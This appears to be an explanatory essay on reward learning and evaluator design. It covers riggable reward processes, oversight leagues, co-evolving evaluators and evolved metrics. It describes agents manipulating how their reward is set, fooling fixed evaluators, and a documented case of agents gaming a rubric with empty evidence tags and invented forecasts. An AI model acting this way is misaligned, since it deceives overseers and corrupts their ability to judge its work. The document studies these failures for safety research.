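An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, the toss makes it equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will reverse the reward.

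Riggable processes can also make an agent waste reward. Suppose that pressing the button in the workshop damages it and reduces the robot's reward by 3, whether A or B is right. The robot still presses it, because $10 - 3 = 7$ is more than the 6 it expects from asking. Sweeping the floor without touching the button would have earned 10 instead of 7 if A is right, and 0 instead of −3 if B is right. Pressing is worse in both cases, but the robot does it because it would value sweeping at only 5 while it remained uncertain.

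Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this, where another policy is certain to earn more under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, the original reward functions can be replaced with others that lead the best policy to make such a sacrifice. So a riggable agent can waste reward in this way, but it won't necessarily do so on a given task.

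They tested the career example with simulated agents on a grid of 12 squares. The father was one square to the left of the start and the mother two squares to the right. The money was above the start and a stethoscope below it. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepted the first answer it heard and gave both careers equal probability if it asked nobody. A second agent treated as correct the answer the mother gave, or would have given if asked. The table gives the values of the best policies, judged by the mother's answer.

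| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

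In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but walks over to hear it because only her actual answer changes its reward function. In the second, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids them because, until it asks, half of its reward function still gives reward for money. The experiment is tiny and its designers chose the layout to produce these results, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often a real system would behave this way.

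The second agent uses a general fix, in which the designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward as the one the learning process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can do the writing itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

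In the workshop, the correct reward becomes the one for the button the owner would have pressed if the robot had waited. If the robot presses A, it remains as uncertain as before, so the best it can expect afterwards is 5, even with no damage. It therefore asks. But the robot must be able to work out what the owner would have done, and the designer must choose a sensible default. In the grid, for example, the mother was right only because the default policy led to her.

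### Training the evaluator against the agent

A robot can also exploit an evaluator without interfering with its evidence. If a model trained on photographs of tidy workshops scores the robot, the model will make mistakes that the robot can find. One proposal, called an *oversight league*, is to keep training the evaluator along with the agent. It assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that people can't improve fast enough to do the evaluating themselves. It also assumes that even a brief lead for the agent could be irreversible, so the evaluator must always stay slightly ahead.

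The agent trains against the latest evaluator to find its weaknesses, and the evaluator trains to recognise the agent's latest tricks. Both also train against older versions of each other so that neither forgets what it has learned. The evaluator gets extra help that the agent doesn't. For example, a program can change an input until the evaluator gives it the highest score, then use the unrealistic result as an example of something bad. The evaluator might also train against simulated future versions of the agent.

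A commenter asked why the evaluator should measure what people want rather than something easier to measure. Many evaluators can fit the same starting examples but score other cases differently. If all the photographs of tidy workshops show a floor without visible dust, one evaluator may learn to check whether the floor is clean, and another whether the camera can see any dust. Both fit the examples, but only the second would rate a workshop as tidy when the dust has been swept under a mat.

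The proposer replied that people supply a fixed set of good examples while the agent supplies an endless stream of increasingly subtle bad ones, which should gradually rule out the wrong evaluators. As evidence, he pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to distinguish them from real photographs. The resulting images are much more realistic than random noise but still contain flaws. He wasn't sure whether pressure from the agent would be enough to produce an accurate evaluator, and suggested that the evaluator could also ask people for new good examples.

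Another weakness of the reply is that somebody has to decide which of the agent's results are bad. If training treats them all as bad, the evaluator will learn to reject both the dust under the mat and a workshop that the robot really has cleaned. The proposal came with no experiments, and its success would depend on how a real system handled these labels.

### Evaluators that change only at checkpoints

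Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system in which evaluators improve along with agents but must do well on examples with known answers. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Their system uses tests instead of proofs. A "meta-agent" edits the code and instructions around the underlying language models, but not the models themselves. Each version in the system's archive contains agents that do a job, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge the results.

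Like EvoRS, the system changes its scoring during the search, but only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, a single frozen evaluator grades all the work. At each checkpoint, the system compares it with newer evaluators on the *anchor*, a fixed set of labelled examples. If an evaluator has judged $S$ of these correctly and $F$ incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution. This is a cautious estimate of its accuracy, which makes it harder for a newer evaluator to win through a few lucky judgements. For example, 8 correct judgements out of 10 give a score of about 0.53, while 80 out of 100 give about 0.73.

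A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it has a higher score. The system then erases every result that depended on the old evaluator, because one evaluator may be stricter than the other about what passes. It regrades old work only when the search returns to it. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which keeps total regrading proportional to the length of the search.

The anchors for reviewing papers were earlier decisions to accept or reject 100 papers. For grading proofs, they were human grades on 100 solutions to olympiad problems. For reviewing code, they were pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that developers had accepted or rejected or, in the DeepSWE benchmark, patches that had passed or failed automatic tests.

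If each evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy, a replacement's true accuracy there can be at most $2\eta$ lower than its predecessor's. With $\eta = 0.03$, accuracy could fall by at most 6 percentage points. This guarantee doesn't cover work that differs from the anchor.

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed:

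| Test | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers, on average | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average proof grade, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming results are objective, but the differences are small. DeepSWE had only 28 test tasks, so 82.1% means 23 solved tasks and 75.0% means 21. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166.

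The improvement in papers is much larger, although one of the four reviewers came from the new system itself. Without that reviewer, acceptance still rises from about 26% to 44%. Finding the best writer also took about five times as much search as the baseline, but a writer found with an amount of search similar to the baseline's reached 38.8% on the full panel. The main weakness is that no person judged the papers. On proofs, the system's best prover falls to 4.03 when the system's own grader is removed, compared with 3.60 for the search with fixed evaluators and 4.08 for a hand-designed program.

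In another experiment, the system changed the task instead of the evaluator. A language model wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk, while the system gradually added obstacles. The resulting agents then had to write rewards for jumping. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them, but five searches per condition are too few to rule out luck.

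It is unclear how much the changing code reviewer contributed to the DeepSWE result. The three reviewers promoted before the system found its best programmer accepted nearly all the patches they judged, including those that failed the tests, so their verdicts could hardly have guided the search. The programmer may instead have benefited from improvements to code that it shared with the reviewer. The last reviewer to take over was much stricter, accepting only about 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones.

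### Removing parts of the system

When Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, which left the search unable to distinguish better writers from worse ones. When they let the reviewer change but kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents. Outdated scores built up, and the system stopped replacing reviewers.

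Results on proof grading were less clear. The full system agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a version whose evaluators couldn't change. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and another version with a fixed evaluator reached 65.7%. None of these experiments removed the anchor.

The anchor can also be too narrow. The best reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators was 88% accurate on human papers and accepted 45% of them, but it accepted 64% to 86% of the machine-written ones. To correct this, the new system collected the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The score was then roughly

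$$Q = \tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac14 p_- + \tfrac14 r,$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are a reviewer's accuracy on good and bad papers in the anchor and $r$ is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. Suppose one reviewer is 88% accurate on both kinds of paper and rejects half the collection, and another is 80% accurate and rejects 90%. The first scores 0.785 and the second 0.825, so the less accurate reviewer wins.

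The search ended with a reviewer that was 80% accurate. It accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict on both, but equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The method also assumes that every paper in the collection deserved rejection. If the writer produced a good paper and the old reviewer accepted it, the next reviewer would score higher for rejecting it. An oversight league would have the same labelling problem.

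### An evaluator built from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator is no longer constrained by its anchor. Their evaluator, which they call a metric, consists of small checks that each look for one fault, such as a crash or an unsourced claim. Each check finds the fault, finds nothing or abstains. The metric combines these results with rules such as "fail the output if any of these checks finds a fault".

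A program searches for good combinations using ten examples, five good and five bad. People didn't label them directly. The same language model that served as the agent did so, by comparing each output with a reference answer. The search scores a combination $e$ as

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\, A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e),$$

where $A_{\text{dev}}$ is its agreement with the ten labels, $A_{\text{train}}$ is its agreement with the majority of the checks on a larger set of unlabelled outputs, and $C$ is its size. The constants $w$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of the last two. With $w = 1$, a metric that matches nine of the ten labels and 80% of the majority verdicts scores 0.72 before the small deduction for size. Two guards exclude any combination that has no usable opinion on the ten examples, or that gives every output the same verdict.

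The metric then grades an agent's practice tasks for 25 rounds, while another program writes advice for the agent based on its failures. The search improves the metric between these 25-round periods. Zhang and colleagues measured the agent's progress on a locked set of test tasks that the metric never used. But the advice program depends partly on this set, because it can undo changes that lower the agent's score there.

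On Python programming, the agent's best improvement with the evolved metric was 106% of that of an agent whose practice was graded by the strongest scorer available. The figure was 110% on database queries and 88% on writing reports. Each result averages three runs on 40 to 48 test tasks, so the figures above 100% don't show that the evolved metric was better than the true answers.

The agent learned even though, on database queries, the metric agreed with the true results only 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because failed attempts produced error messages, which were useful even when the verdict was wrong. In an earlier version of the task, when most of the agent's errors stopped a query from running, the metric had agreed with the true results 85% of the time. Once the agent had better information about the database, most of its remaining queries ran but returned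 the wrong values, which simple checks couldn't detect.

Zhang and colleagues then turned off the guards and the rule for undoing harmful changes. On the report task, the metric collapsed in all three runs. The search chose a check that almost never found a fault and gave it a perfect selection score. The resulting metric passed 94% to 100% of the agent's practice attempts, compared with 75% to 83% with the guards on. The metric did not collapse when they left the guards on and stopped removing useless checks.

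The agents trained with the collapsed metric did as well on the locked tasks as the others, apparently because practice helped even without meaningful scores. A designer who looked only at the agents' performance would have missed the metric's failure. Using the metric for another purpose, such as deciding which reports to publish, would then have been dangerous.

### Catching a trick from outside

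The report task also produced a clear case of reward hacking. The existing scoring rubric counted tags that linked a report to its evidence. Agents learned to write the tag in place of the number it should have supported, and to invent confident forecasts. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but a stronger language model that took no part in training preferred the reports from before training in 88% of the pairs where it reached a consistent decision.

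Zhang and colleagues added a check for tags without numbers and changed the feedback to call for both a tag and a number. The share of tags without a number fell from about 30% to 1%, and the rubric score rose further. The outside judge still preferred the old reports almost as often as before. Its explanations cited the tags themselves as a fault, although the task required them. After the researchers explained the format in the judge's instructions, it preferred the new reports in 77% of decided pairs, compared with 51.5% for the reports from before the repair.

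The second comparison is good evidence that the repair helped, because it used the same instructions for both sets of reports. But the researchers rewrote those instructions after seeing the judge's first verdicts, and no person compared the reports. The outside judge was useful because it found a fault that the rubric rewarded, though someone who understood the task had to notice the judge's own mistake.

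### What a fixed reference can secure

An agent can't change labels that people wrote before it acted, as long as it can't access the stored copy. These labels can therefore keep a system from promoting an evaluator that has become much worse on the labeled examples, and can expose one that passes everything. In a blog post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe such an anchor as a floor that stops evaluation from drifting, but acknowledge that it limits the evaluator to what the anchor can measure.

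Suppose the reference in the workshop example consists of 100 past jobs for which the owner's wishes are known. If the robot didn't press the button in any of those jobs, an evaluator that trusts every button press will get the same score as one that checks who pressed it. Adding more jobs like these won't help. The same objection applies to oversight leagues and to any other fixed reference.

Training can amplify an evaluator's rare mistakes. An evaluator that wrongly accepts 1% of bad results has about a 37% chance of correctly rejecting 100 bad examples in a row. But if a robot makes 300 independent bad attempts, there is about a 95% chance that the evaluator accepts at least one. Training then makes the robot more likely to repeat the accepted behavior. Soon the evaluator may misjudge most of the robot's work, even though its accuracy on the reference is still 99%. Even a perfect evaluator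 wouldn't guarantee inner alignment, because a robot can earn the right scores while pursuing a different goal.

People can discover a new trick by adding the robot's recent work to the reference and labeling it. But the robot's actions then affect the evidence again, and it may learn to produce work that misleads the labelers. They can reduce this risk by inspecting the workshop themselves instead of relying on the robot's report or camera. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. They leave open whether a compromise exists that is almost unriggable but still easy to correct.
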